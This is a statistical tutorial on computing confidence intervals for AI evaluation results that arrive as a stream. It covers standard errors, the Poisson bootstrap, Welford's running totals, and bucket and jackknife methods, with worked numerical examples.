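# Confidence intervals for AI evaluation results that arrive as a stream

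## What an interval on an evaluation score means, and what a stream makes difficult

An AI evaluation gives an AI system a set of tasks and scores the results. Each task, called an item, might be a multiple-choice question, a programming problem, or a prompt that tries to elicit a prohibited answer. The main result is usually the mean of the item scores. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a language model that answers 720 of 1,000 questions correctly has a score of 0.72.

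That figure is an estimate. Another 1,000 questions of the same kind would probably have produced a slightly different score. Asking the same 1,000 again might also change the score, because language models pick their words partly at random. A confidence interval is a range around the score that indicates how far off it could be. Evaluators of AI systems have been slow to report them. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, describes evaluation pipelines that treat models as deterministic functions and calls the adoption of statistical methods uneven.

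Many methods for computing an interval assume that the evaluator has access to all the item scores at once. In a stream, scores arrive one at a time or in batches, and a program processes each score once and then discards it. Some intervals are as easy to compute on a stream as on a stored file, but others need a different method.

### From 720 correct answers to an interval

The standard error is the standard deviation that the score would show if someone repeated the evaluation many times, each time with 1,000 fresh items of the same kind. Nobody does this. A formula estimates the standard error from the single evaluation that took place, and for scores of 0 and 1 it needs only the proportion correct, p, and the number of items, n:

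SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.72 × 0.28/1,000) ≈ 0.0142

By the central limit theorem, the mean of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 0.72 ± 1.96 × 0.0142, or about 0.692 to 0.748. The interval's width is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many items.

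The 95% describes the procedure: if it were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals it produced would contain the true value. The single interval from 0.692 to 0.748 either contains the true value or does not. The share of intervals that actually contain it is called the coverage. A nominal 95% procedure can have 70% coverage if its assumptions are wrong, and statisticians check for this by simulating data with a known true value.

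For scores that can take values between 0 and 1, such as partial credit, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula:

SE = √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)))

Here sᵢ is the score on item i and s̄ is the mean. Miller points out that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the 0/1 formula throughout, even for fractional scores, which tends to make the interval too wide. For example, if every one of 1,000 answers earned exactly 0.72, the scores would have no spread and the general formula would return zero, but the 0/1 formula would still return 0.0142.

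### Two true values

The "true value" in the definition of coverage can be either the score the model would reach on these 1,000 items if it answered each of them over and over, or its score on the wider population of items that the 1,000 are supposed to represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

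The difference shows up in the variance. Suppose the model has its own probability of success on each item, pᵢ. Its score then varies for two reasons: which items the evaluation happens to contain, and how the model happens to answer them. With one answer per item, the variance of the mean is

(variance of the pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n

for the population. For the fixed set only the second term counts, since a repeat would use the same items.

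Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both terms in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They had 16 models attempt 99 recent LeetCode programming problems five times under each of two prompts, and LeetCode's own judge passed or failed each program. On average, a model got the same result all five times on about 80% of the problems, so most of the variance lay between problems. For GPT-4.1, which scored 59.6% with the more detailed prompt, the 95% interval was 18.2 percentage points wide for the population and 4.1 points wide for the fixed set. Treating the 495 runs as independent gave a width of 8.6 points, which is too narrow for the population and too wide for the fixed set.

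They then simulated 1,000 data sets with the variance components of another model, Qwen-Plus, and counted how often each nominal 95% interval contained each true value:

| Interval | Width (points) | Coverage, population | Coverage, fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs pooled | 8.4 | 66.6% | 100.0% |
| Built for the population | 17.3 | 95.6% | 100.0% |
| Built for the fixed set | 4.1 | 34.7% | 93.6% |

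A reader who takes the 4.1-point interval as a statement about programming ability in general will be wrong about two times in three.

The interval of 0.692 to 0.748 from the worked example is for the population. If the variance of the 1,000 answers split as it did for the median model in the LeetCode data, with about 74% between items, the standard error for the fixed set would be about 0.0072 and the interval about 0.706 to 0.734. But an evaluator with one answer per item cannot know the split, because a single correct answer is compatible with a pᵢ of 0.5 and with a pᵢ of 1. Zhou and colleagues note that the fixed-set interval cannot be estimated until the model has attempted the items at least twice.

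Which of the two to report depends on the use. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) recommends the fixed set for reporting performance on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems, and the population when the problems represent a kind of task. The choice can change the conclusion of a comparison. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes work by Keller and colleagues, compares models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and notes that two models may differ significantly on the benchmark itself but not in generalized accuracy.

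An interval can also describe the score on a fixed set when the evaluator asks only some of its questions, and the uncertainty then comes from the questions left out. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) treat a whole benchmark suite as a finite population and use results from earlier models to choose which questions to ask. They needed up to five times fewer queries to get intervals as narrow as those from random selection.

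The population reading assumes that the items were drawn at random, which is rarely strictly true. The LeetCode problems were the most recent ones, and Zhou and colleagues call the population reading of their own data an idealisation. Most benchmarks probably aren't random samples either. A stream of new prompts or conversations usually has no fixed set to return to, so the population is the natural target, but it is uncertain whether next month's items will resemble this month's.

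### Efron's bootstrap and why it needs the stored results

Formulas like the two above exist for means. For other statistics the general-purpose tool is the bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979. The difficulty it addresses is that the standard error concerns repeated samples from a population that nobody can see. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, puts the observed sample in the population's place:

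1. Treat the n observed scores as if they were the whole population, each with probability 1/n.
2. Draw n scores from them at random, with replacement, so that some scores turn up twice or more and others not at all.
3. Compute the statistic on the redrawn scores. The result is one replicate.

A computer repeats the second and third steps B times, often a thousand or more. The standard deviation of the B replicates estimates the standard error, and the range from their 2.5th to 97.5th percentile is a simple 95% interval.

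Efron's first example is a set of scores of 0 and 1, for which the bootstrap standard deviation can be calculated without computer simulation. With 720 correct answers in 1,000, each redraw has a 0.72 probability of picking a correct answer, so the standard deviation of the replicates is √(0.72 × 0.28/1,000), or 0.0142, as before. Miller therefore considers the bootstrap unnecessary for the mean of a large number of questions, although evaluators commonly use it for that.

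The median is a better example of the bootstrap's advantage. An older method, the jackknife, recomputes a statistic with one observation left out at a time, and its estimate of the median's variance stays wrong however much data there is. The bootstrap estimate converges to the right value, but it varies a lot in small samples: when Efron simulated 200 samples of 13 observations, the bootstrap estimates of the median's typical error averaged 1.01 against a true value of 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.31 across samples.

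Redrawing amounts to giving each item a count of how many times it was drawn. For example, if five items have scores 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and the draw picks items 1, 3, 3, 4 and 5, the counts are 1, 0, 2, 1, 1. The replicate is then (1 + 2 + 1)/5 = 0.8, against an original mean of 0.6. The counts follow a multinomial distribution, in which each count averages 1 and the counts sum to the number of items, N.

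The standard bootstrap fails on a stream for two reasons. First, step 2 needs old scores, so the whole sample has to stay in memory, as Palm and Nagler (2023) observe in *An Online Bootstrap for Time Series*. Second, N is unknown. If we knew N in advance, we could give each item its counts on arrival, one per replicate, and then discard it. The first item's count would be the number of successes in N trials with probability 1/N, the second item's count would come from the draws left over, and so on. Without N, there is no distribution to draw the first count from. Chamandy, Muralidharan and colleagues (2012), in *Estimating Uncertainty for Massive Data Streams*, a paper from Google, call the standard bootstrap infeasible on streams because N is unknown and very large.

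The dependence on N is weak, however. The chance that a redraw misses a given item is 0.25 when N is 2, 0.349 when N is 10 and 0.368 when N is 1,000, and it hardly changes for larger N. This makes it possible to use random weights that don't depend on N.

### What running totals can do without resampling

Computing a confidence interval for a proportion requires only the number of items and the number of successes, so the individual results don't need to be kept. For example, 720 successes on 1,000 items give an interval from 0.692 to 0.748.

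The mean of any other score needs three numbers: the count n, the running mean m, and the sum of squared deviations from the mean, M. All three start at zero. Welford (1962), in *Note on a Method for Calculating Corrected Sums of Squares and Products*, published the update that is now standard. When a score x arrives:

- n ← n + 1
- d ← x − m
- m ← m + d/n
- M ← M + d(x − m), using the new m

After n scores, the variance of the scores is M/(n − 1) and the standard error of the mean is √(M/(n(n − 1))). If the scores are 0.4, 1.0 and 0.1, the mean goes from 0.4 to 0.7 to 0.5, and M goes from 0 to 0.18 to 0.42. The final value of M equals the sum of the three scores' squared deviations from 0.5.

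Keeping the plain sum and sum of squares is algebraically equivalent, but the last step then subtracts two large, nearly equal numbers. The four values 10⁹ + 4, 10⁹ + 7, 10⁹ + 13 and 10⁹ + 16 have a variance of 30, but this method can return about −171 in double precision. This seldom happens with scores between 0 and 1, but it might with timestamps and token counts. Two machines that have each processed part of the data can also combine their totals, and the joint M is Mₐ + M_b + (mₐ − m_b)² × nₐn_b/(nₐ + n_b), where a and b label the machines.

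Running totals stretch to ratios as well. Suppose each item contributes a numerator y and a denominator x, and the statistic is r = Σy/Σx. A standard approximation, the delta method, puts its standard error at

√(Σy² − 2rΣxy + r²Σx²) / Σx

and a program can accumulate all five sums in one pass. One version of F1, a common score for labelling tasks, is a ratio of this sort. It equals twice the number of correct labels, divided by that same number plus the wrong labels and the missed ones. If the evaluator instead computes an F1 for each item and averages the results, the statistic is a mean and Welford's update is enough.

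Resampling is useful where such derivations get long or fail. The formula for a quantile, such as the median response time, involves the density of the data at that quantile, which is hard to estimate. An index that combines an F1, a refusal rate and a 95th percentile would need a formula for each ingredient and for how they vary together. The bootstrap recomputes the whole index on each resample and needs no derivation. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026) uses the bootstrap for precision, the share of a model's labels that are right, and recall, the share of the right labels that the model finds. With 20,000 resamples, the interval for precision on one of the paper's measures was 86.58% to 88.76% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 90.63% to 92.69% for a small fine-tuned model.

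Quantiles are hard to compute on a stream, even without estimating their uncertainty, because no short list of running totals determines a median. A one-pass program can only approximate it.

### When results really are a stream

Chamandy and colleagues worked with samples that run to a billion units or more. One of their examples is the click rate on advertisements, broken down by 10,000 advertisers and 100 countries. A single user's searches land on different servers, so no machine holds that user's complete record, and even running totals can give the wrong sum of squares. A user who sees two advertisements on one machine and three on another should add 5² = 25 to the sum, but the two machines add 4 + 9 = 13. When a user's records resemble each other, the resulting standard error is too small.

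An AI company that scores live conversations with a deployed model could be in a similar position, and so could anyone who spreads a very large evaluation over many machines and collects only summaries. A legal or contractual ban on retention can have the same effect on a much smaller evaluation if it covers the scores as well as the text. Open-ended red-teaming, in which testers keep trying to provoke prohibited output until time or money runs out, is a stream in the sense that nobody knows the final N in advance. The testers can still use Efron's bootstrap if they store their results, because they can resample from whatever has accumulated so far. The unknown N matters only if they discard results as they go.

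Evaluators can usually keep every per-item score from an ordinary benchmark, even when the results arrive as a stream. A million items take up 16 megabytes, with eight bytes for each identifier and eight for each score. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library that compares evaluation results, starting from the per-item table that evaluation programs already produce. Test content that must stay secret is usually not an obstacle either, because a table of scores can leave out the questions and answers. The data that Zhou and colleagues released consist of problem identifiers and pass-or-fail outcomes for 15,840 runs, without the generated programs, and anyone can run the ordinary bootstrap on them.

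## Random weights in place of a stored sample (1981 to 2012)

A redraw can be recorded as the number of times each score was drawn, so a program can leave the original scores in place and multiply each one by its count. Chaibub Neto (2015), in *Speeding Up Non-Parametric Bootstrap Computations for Statistics Based on Sample Moments*, used this method to bootstrap the correlation between test scores and grades at 82 American law schools. It was roughly eight times as fast as building a new data set for every replicate. With larger samples, drawing the counts took most of the computing time.

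Weighting works on a stream only if the counts don't have to sum to N. Without that requirement, each item can get its own random weight when it arrives.

### Where the Poisson weights come from

An ordinary resample consists of N picks, and each pick lands on a given item with probability 1/N. The number of times that the item turns up, K, therefore follows a binomial distribution:

P(K = k) = C(N, k) × (1/N)ᵏ × (1 − 1/N)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

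Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the N picks land on the item. As N grows, C(N, k)/Nᵏ approaches 1/k! and the last factor approaches 1/e, so

P(K = k) → 1/(e × k!)

This is the Poisson distribution with mean 1, and N no longer appears in it. The two distributions are already close for small samples:

| Times drawn | N = 10 | N = 1,000 | Poisson, mean 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3487 | 0.3677 | 0.3679 |
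| 1 | 0.3874 | 0.3681 | 0.3679 |
| 2 | 0.1937 | 0.1840 | 0.1839 |
| 3 | 0.0574 | 0.0613 | 0.0613 |
| 4 or more | 0.0128 | 0.0189 | 0.0190 |

The Poisson weights are also independent of one another, unlike the ordinary counts. An ordinary resample has exactly N picks, so picking one item three times leaves fewer for the rest, which gives the counts a slight negative correlation of −1/(N − 1). The total of the Poisson weights varies from replicate to replicate, with a mean of N and a standard deviation of √N. For 1,000 items, it usually lies between about 937 and 1,063.

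### From Rubin to online bagging

In 1981, before random weights were used on streams, the statistician Donald Rubin introduced the Bayesian bootstrap, which replaces the whole-number counts of Efron's bootstrap with continuous weights. Efron's bootstrap simulates how an estimate would vary over repeated samples, while Rubin's gives a posterior distribution, which describes how probable different values of the unknown quantity are given the data. In each replicate, the n items receive positive weights that sum to 1, and every such set of weights is equally likely. This is a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1.

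Rubin considered the two methods quite similar in how they work and in the conclusions they lead to, and he warned that both depend on somewhat peculiar assumptions. For example, neither gives any weight to a value that does not appear in the sample. If a model answers all 50 questions correctly, both methods give an accuracy of exactly 1 in every replicate.

The variance of the Bayesian bootstrap's weights is n/(n + 1) times that of the ordinary bootstrap's weights. For scores of 0 and 1, the variance of the replicates is therefore p(1 − p)/(n + 1) instead of p(1 − p)/n, a difference of 0.1% with 1,000 items.

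*Second-Order Correctness of the Poisson Bootstrap* (Babu, Pathak and Rao, 1999) uses the name "Poisson bootstrap" for a method that draws an independent Poisson count for each item but rejects the whole set of counts unless a fixed number of them, about 63% of n, are above zero. The method would not work on a stream because that number depends on n. Babu, Pathak and Rao had previously worked with a scheme in which the draws depended on each other, and they used Poisson counts because independence made a rigorous proof possible. They proved that the method is second-order correct, which means that its error in approximating the distribution of a suitably standardized mean shrinks faster than 1/√n. The error of the normal approximation generally does not shrink that fast because the approximation ignores skewness.

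The streaming version came from machine learning. Bagging trains many models on different bootstrap samples of the training data and combines their predictions by averaging or majority vote. *Online Bagging and Boosting* (Oza and Russell, 2001) presented a version for training examples that arrive one at a time. For each example, the algorithm draws a separate number k for each of the M models from the Poisson distribution with mean 1, and updates that model on the example k times. It can then discard the example. A streaming bootstrap uses the same mechanism but measures the spread of the replicates instead of combining them.

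Oza's later NASA paper, also titled *Online Bagging and Boosting*, compared the ordinary and online versions with 100 models each. With naive Bayes classifiers, which learn by counting, the two had almost identical accuracies of 0.7637 and 0.7636 on a census data set with 199,523 training examples, and 0.8354 and 0.8401 on a genetics data set with only 84. Neural networks did worse online, with accuracy falling from 0.8399 to 0.7451 on the Connect-4 data set. But the accuracy of a single network without resampling also fell, from 0.8199 to 0.7042, when it could go through the data only once, so the random weights were probably not the main cause.

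Lee and Clyde (2004), in *Lossless Online Bayesian Bagging*, pointed out that online bagging only approximates ordinary bagging, because Poisson counts need not sum to n. They showed that Rubin's version has an exact online equivalent. If the program draws an independent weight for each item from the exponential distribution with mean 1, then divides each weight by the total, the shares follow exactly the distribution that Rubin specified. It can do this division at any point in the stream, so it doesn't need to know n in advance. Exponential weights are also never zero, so every replicate contains every item. But the program that computes the statistic has to accept fractional weights, whereas with Poisson weights it only has to process an item several times.

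In biostatistics, Hanley and MacGibbon also described replacing ordinary counts with Poisson counts, in *Creating Non-parametric Bootstrap Samples Using Poisson Frequencies* (2006). Chamandy and colleagues (2012) mention their paper as one of several scattered appearances of the method, which people had mainly regarded as a computational trick. Poisson counts can be easier to draw than counts with a fixed sum, and on a stream they become necessary.

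### The algorithm

To bootstrap a mean on a stream, the program keeps two numbers for each of the B replicates: a weighted sum T and a weight total W. All of them start at zero. When a score s arrives, the program does the following for each replicate:

1. Draw a weight w from the Poisson distribution with mean 1.
2. Add w × s to T.
3. Add w to W.

The program then discards the score. Each replicate's current value is T/W. With 1,000 replicates, the program stores 2,000 numbers, or 16 kilobytes at eight bytes each, however many items it has processed.

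Take five items with the scores 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, whose mean is 0.6, and three replicates with the weights (2, 0, 1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 3, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 0, 1, 0). The table shows T/W for each replicate after each item:

| Item | Score | Replicate 1 | Replicate 2 | Replicate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2/2 | 0/0 | 1/1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2/2 | 0/1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3/3 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4/4 | 3/4 | 2/4 |
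| 5 | 0 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 3/5 = 0.6 | 2/4 = 0.5 |

The weights sum to 5 in the first two replicates, which could have come from an ordinary bootstrap, and to 4 in the third, which could not. The second replicate is undefined after the first item, when its total weight is still zero.

Ratios work the same way. In *An introduction to the Poisson bootstrap*, Najmi uses the example of the average cost of a click on an advertisement, by country. For each replicate, the program keeps a weighted sum of costs and a weighted sum of clicks, and divides the first by the second. Within a replicate, a row's cost and clicks get the same weight. An extra replicate with all weights equal to 1 gives the ordinary estimate. For an index made of several means or ratios, the program keeps the weighted sums for each component and computes the index B times at the end. For medians and other quantiles, the approximate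 one-pass method has to accept weights.

### Why the weight total has to be in the denominator

The spread of these replicates should match the formula for the standard error of a proportion. To check this, let p be the score on n items and let wᵢ be the weights in one replicate. The distance between the replicate and the score is

T/W − p = Σwᵢ(sᵢ − p) / Σwᵢ

With many items the denominator is close to n. In the numerator the scores are fixed and only the weights are random. They are independent and each has a variance of 1, so the variance of the numerator is Σ(sᵢ − p)². The np correct answers contribute (1 − p)² each and the n(1 − p) wrong ones contribute p² each:

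np(1 − p)² + n(1 − p)p² = np(1 − p)

Dividing by n² gives p(1 − p)/n, the same variance as in the formula.

Dividing T by the number of items, n, rather than by the sum of the weights makes the interval too wide. The two divisors are equal in the ordinary bootstrap, where the weights always sum to n, but here the sum varies. The variance of T/n is Σsᵢ²/n², which equals p/n for scores of 0 and 1. For 720 of 1,000, the standard error is then √(0.72/1,000) = 0.0268 instead of 0.0142, and the 95% interval, from 0.667 to 0.773, is nearly twice as wide as it should be.

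The mistake is easiest to see when every answer is correct. T and W are then equal, so T/W is 1 in every replicate. But T/n varies with the total weight, and with 1,000 items its standard deviation is 0.032, even though the scores are all the same.

The wrong standard error is too large by a factor of 1/√(1 − p), which is 1.9 for a score of 0.72 and 10 for a score of 0.99, but only 1.005 for a rate of 0.01. Someone who tests a program on rare failures could easily overlook the mistake, so a high score makes a better test case.

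The larger variance is useful when the quantity of interest is a total, such as the number of flagged conversations in a week, because the number of conversations is also uncertain. For a total of 720, T without any division has a standard deviation of √720, or 26.8, which is correct if the number of conversations varies from week to week like a Poisson count.

The derivation used only two properties of the weights, a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. Any independent weights with these properties, including exponential weights, give the same standard error in a large sample. Statisticians call this family the multiplier bootstrap. When the results of some items depend on each other, related methods give those items equal or correlated weights.

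The choice of distribution has more effect on the shape of the replicates. The third central moment, which measures asymmetry, is 1 for Poisson weights and 2 for exponential weights. With 10 failures in 1,000 items, the replicates have a skewness of about 0.3 with Poisson weights, as in the ordinary bootstrap, and about 0.6 with exponential weights. With 720 correct answers in 1,000, the skewness is negligible for both.

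### From replicates to an interval

As in the ordinary bootstrap, the B replicates give a 95% interval either as the score ± 1.96 standard errors or as a percentile interval. For the standard error, Chamandy and colleagues measure the spread of the replicates around the original score:

S² = (1/B) × Σ(replicate − score)²

With 1,000 replicates in ascending order, the percentile interval runs from about the 25th to the 975th.

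For 720 correct answers in 1,000, the two intervals are nearly the same. They differ when the replicates are skewed or close to the lowest or highest possible score. With 98 correct answers in 100, the first method gives 0.953 to 1.007, which includes impossible scores. The percentile interval, about 0.95 to 1.00, stays within the possible range, but two failures are too few for either method to be reliable.

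Both intervals contain some noise because B is finite. If the replicates are approximately normal and ξ is the true standard error, then BS²/ξ² follows a chi-squared distribution with B degrees of freedom, which has a variance of 2B. The variance of S² is therefore 2ξ⁴/B, which is also the result that Chamandy and colleagues prove for large samples. Relative to ξ², the typical error of S² is √(2/B). Taking the square root halves a small relative error, so the typical error of the estimated standard error is 1/√(2B):

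| B | Typical error of the standard error | Typical range if the true value is 0.0142 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 0.0110 to 0.0174 |
| 20 | 16% | 0.0120 to 0.0164 |
| 100 | 7% | 0.0132 to 0.0152 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.0139 to 0.0145 |

More items don't reduce this error, because n does not appear in it. In the worked example with five items and three replicates, S is 0.13, while the formula gives 0.22.

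A noisy standard error also lowers the coverage. With 10 replicates, the score ± 1.96 estimated standard errors contains the true value about 92% of the time instead of 95%, even if everything else is right. Replacing 1.96 with 2.23, the corresponding value from Student's t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, corrects this but widens the interval.

Percentile intervals need more replicates because each end depends on a few extreme values. Since 2.5% of 20 replicates is half a replicate, 20 are too few for a 95% percentile interval. With 1,000, each end is typically off by about 8% of a standard error, compared with about 4% for the first method, and matching the first method's accuracy would take nearly four times as many replicates. Najmi suggests 20 replicates for a useful standard error and 1,000 for a percentile interval.

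There is rarely a reason to use fewer than 1,000 replicates for an AI evaluation. Even with separate results for 50 categories of question, the program stores only 100,000 numbers. Google had a stronger reason to use fewer, because 1,000 replicates of each click rate for its million combinations of advertiser and country would require storing two billion numbers.

Where a variance formula exists, it gives a steadier estimate than any practical number of replicates. According to Chamandy and colleagues, the variance estimate from B replicates on N items is more variable than the delta method's by a factor on the order of N/B, or about 1,000 for a million items and 1,000 replicates. But with 1,000 replicates, the typical error in an interval's width is only about 2%, which seldom matters.

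### How close it comes to the ordinary bootstrap

The proof that Poisson weights are good enough uses the fact that a Poisson resample, given its weight total M, is an ordinary resample with M draws instead of N. Chamandy and colleagues compare the two resamples by letting them share as many draws as possible. The larger resample then has |M − N| additional draws, usually about √N. With 10,000 items, that is around 100 draws, so the two resamples share about 99% of their draws.

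From this they derive how fast the two methods converge. A sample's distribution differs from the population's on the order of 1/√N, and any bootstrap inherits this error because it treats the sample as the population. The Poisson and ordinary versions differ from each other by at most on the order of N^(−3/4). Ignoring constants, these are 0.01 and 0.001 for 10,000 items. The difference between the two versions is therefore smaller than the error they share, and it shrinks relative to that error as the sample grows.

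The result also means that the Poisson bootstrap shares the weaknesses of the ordinary one. Both assume independent items from a single population, and Poisson weights don't help if that assumption is false. Chamandy and colleagues add that some of the finer accuracy results for the bootstrap may not hold in their applications, because those results require a statistic whose distribution doesn't depend on unknown quantities, and the estimates in their applications are not divided by standard errors. The 1999 result of Babu and colleagues concerned standardized statistics.

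A replicate is empty if all N of its weights are zero, which happens with probability e⁻ᴺ. T/W is then undefined, and the expected value of 1/W is infinite unless empty replicates are excluded. Formally, the procedure of Chamandy and colleagues starts again from the beginning whenever any replicate is empty. Restarting would require a second pass over the data, but with B replicates the probability of this is at most Be⁻ᴺ. For 1,000 replicates, that bound is about two in a million with 20 items and negligible with 100.

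With five items, however, about 7 replicates in 1,000 are empty. This can happen even in a very large evaluation, because N is the number of items behind each reported figure. If only five of a million conversations concern a topic, its success rate has this problem. Any ratio has the same problem when few items contribute to its denominator.

Najmi considers the variation in the weight total unimportant for ratios of sums over about 100 items or more. The variance formula supports this. A replicate with weight total M is the mean of M ordinary draws, so its variance is p(1 − p)/M. Averaging over the possible totals gives a variance larger than the ordinary bootstrap's by a fraction of about 1/n. With 100 items, the variance is 1% larger and the standard error 0.5% larger. With fewer items, an evaluator who still has the scores might as well use the ordinary bootstrap.

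### The test on Google's data

Chamandy and colleagues tested the method on records from Google's search engine. They created 1,000 synthetic experiments, each averaging about 1% of a day's traffic, by assigning users at random to a treatment group and a control group. For each group they computed a ratio that measured users' satisfaction with their interaction with advertisements, which they could not describe further for confidentiality reasons. They then multiplied the numerator for the treated users by random numbers with a mean of 1.005, so the true effect was a relative increase of 0.5%. This let them count how many of the nominal 90% intervals contained the true effect.

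They computed 1,000 replicates and also tried only 20 or 100 of them. For comparison, they used two versions of the delta method. One treated every search as independent, which takes little computing but underestimates the variance. The other gathered each user's searches in one place first, which takes too much computing for most of Google's applications. They also tested a less computationally intensive scheme that divides the users into separate groups.

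Intervals from 20 replicates performed poorly, and percentile intervals were the worst. With 1,000 replicates, the resource-intensive delta method had almost no practical advantage left, and the authors concluded that 1,000 was enough. A simulation with no effect gave similar results.

They also compared every treatment replicate with every control replicate, which gives B² differences instead of B. The two groups contain different users, so there is no reason to pair each treatment replicate with only one control replicate. In certain situations this is about twice as efficient, and it noticeably improved the intervals from 20 replicates. The same would apply to two AI models tested on separate sets of items. If both models answered the same items, each item should instead have the same weight for both models within a replicate, so that the difficulty of the items cancels out.

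The experiment is good evidence that the method works at Google's scale, but weaker evidence that it works for a typical benchmark. It used a single statistic whose estimates were close to normally distributed, which favours the delta method, and even its smallest samples were far larger than is usual in AI evaluation. The 1,000 experiments also overlapped slightly, so the paper probably understates how much the intervals vary. For a benchmark of a few hundred items, the better argument for the method is that Poisson weights differ little from ordinary bootstrap weights, and statisticians already know how the ordinary bootstrap behaves in small samples.

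Google later built the Poisson bootstrap into its analysis infrastructure, where Najmi describes it as widely used. Qin, Petricek and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Online Bootstrapping for Large Scale Learning*, added it to Vowpal Wabbit, an open-source program that trains models on data too large for memory. Drawing the weights takes little computation, because a table of 20 probabilities covers every value whose probability a computer can distinguish from zero. The program also reads each example only once for all the replicates. On a collection of 781,265 texts, reading took most of the running time, so additional replicates added little to it.

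Qin and colleagues also had to handle examples that already carry a weight, for example because an evaluation samples some kinds of prompt more heavily than others and corrects for this afterwards. For an item with weight V, one could draw from a Poisson distribution with mean V, or draw from a Poisson distribution with mean 1 and multiply the result by V. They chose the second method. With a weight of 0.01, the first would return zero 99% of the time, leaving the item out of almost every replicate.

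## Cheaper one-pass methods and what evaluation software adopted

With 1,000 replicates, the Poisson bootstrap draws 1,000 weights for every item and updates 1,000 pairs of totals. For 1,000 questions, that takes a million small operations, which a computer finishes almost at once. A billion log records require a trillion operations, and a company may want to repeat them for every metric and user group. Four other methods need less work per item. Streaming buckets and the delete-a-group jackknife divide the stream into groups and compare them, while reservoir sampling and the bag of little bootstraps keep a small part of the results.

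### Streaming buckets

Chamandy and colleagues proposed streaming buckets in the same paper as their Poisson bootstrap. The method needs less computation than the bootstrap, and they tested it on Google's data. When an item arrives, the program picks one of b buckets at random, adds the score to that bucket's total and adds 1 to its count. Each item takes one update, however many buckets there are.

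At the end, each bucket has its own score. These scores vary more than the overall score would, because each comes from only about N/b items. If the standard error of the statistic shrinks with 1/√N, the variance of a single bucket is b times too large, so the program divides by b:

S² = Σ(bucket score − overall score)² / (b(b − 1))

Suppose the 720 correct answers in 1,000 fall into four equal buckets like this:

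| Bucket | Correct out of 250 | Score | Score on the other 750 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 0.68 | 0.733 |
| 2 | 185 | 0.74 | 0.713 |
| 3 | 175 | 0.70 | 0.727 |
| 4 | 190 | 0.76 | 0.707 |

The squared distances from 0.72 add up to 0.004. Dividing by 4 × 3 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0183, against 0.0142 from the formula for a proportion. The difference is noise, since the typical error of an estimate from b buckets is about 1/√(2(b − 1)). That is 41% for four buckets and 16% for 20, about the same as with an equal number of bootstrap replicates.

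Random allocation makes the buckets unequal in size. With 1,000 items and 20 buckets, the average size is 50 and the standard deviation is about 7. This variation raises the standard error by only about 1%. A single machine could avoid it by assigning items to the buckets in turn, but a pattern that repeats every 20 items would then distort the result. Google's data are spread over many machines, so its program chooses the bucket from a hash of the user's identifier, a fixed rule that turns the identifier into a random-looking number. Every machine then puts a user's records into the same bucket without communicating with the others.

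More buckets reduce the noise but also make each bucket smaller. This does no harm to a mean, since with one item per bucket the expression for S² becomes the general formula for the standard error of a mean. But a ratio or an F1 behaves differently in a small sample than in a large one, and rescaling doesn't correct for that. Chamandy and colleagues prove that for such statistics the best number of buckets grows no faster than √N. √N is about 32 for 1,000 items and 1,000 for a million, but the result only limits the rate of growth, so the best number in a given case could be some multiple of √N.

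The method fails when buckets are nearly empty. With 100 items and 20 buckets, there is an 11% chance that at least one bucket gets no items. A Poisson replicate of the same 100 items is practically never empty.

### Leaving out one group at a time

The delete-a-group jackknife keeps the same totals and updates them in the same way, but uses them differently at the end. For each group, the program subtracts the group's totals from the overall totals and computes the statistic on everything else, as in the last column of the table. The variance estimate is

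S² = ((b − 1)/b) × Σ(score without the group − average of these scores)²

In the example, this again gives a standard error of 0.0183. The two methods always agree when the score is a mean and the groups are the same size, because leaving out a group moves the score away from that group's mean by 1/(b − 1) of the distance between them.

Streaming buckets and the jackknife differ for other statistics. Suppose the metric is precision and a model has flagged 40 of 100 answers. With 20 groups, two or three will usually contain no flagged answer, so their precision is undefined and streaming buckets can't use them. The jackknife leaves out one group at a time and computes precision on the other 95% of the data, which still contain nearly all of the 40 flagged answers. This makes it the better choice for ratios on small samples, and it adds no work during the stream.

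The ordinary jackknife works poorly for the median because leaving out one item can only move the median to a neighbouring value. Removing a group of 50 can move it across many values, which also largely avoids this problem. Approximate quantile summaries usually don't allow subtraction, but many kinds can be merged, so a program can leave out one group by merging the summaries of the other 19.

The jackknife still fails for a statistic that depends on a single item, such as the length of the longest response. With 20 groups, that length changes only when the program leaves out the group that contains the longest response, so 19 of the 20 values are identical. The jackknife also yields only a standard error, so a skewed statistic gets a symmetric interval. With few groups, it is as noisy as streaming buckets.

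### A reservoir of stored results

A reservoir sample is a random sample of fixed size from a stream of unknown length. The program stores the first k results. After that, result number i replaces a randomly chosen stored result with probability k/i. If k is 1,000, the 2,000th result has a 50% chance of entering the sample and the 100,000th has a 1% chance.

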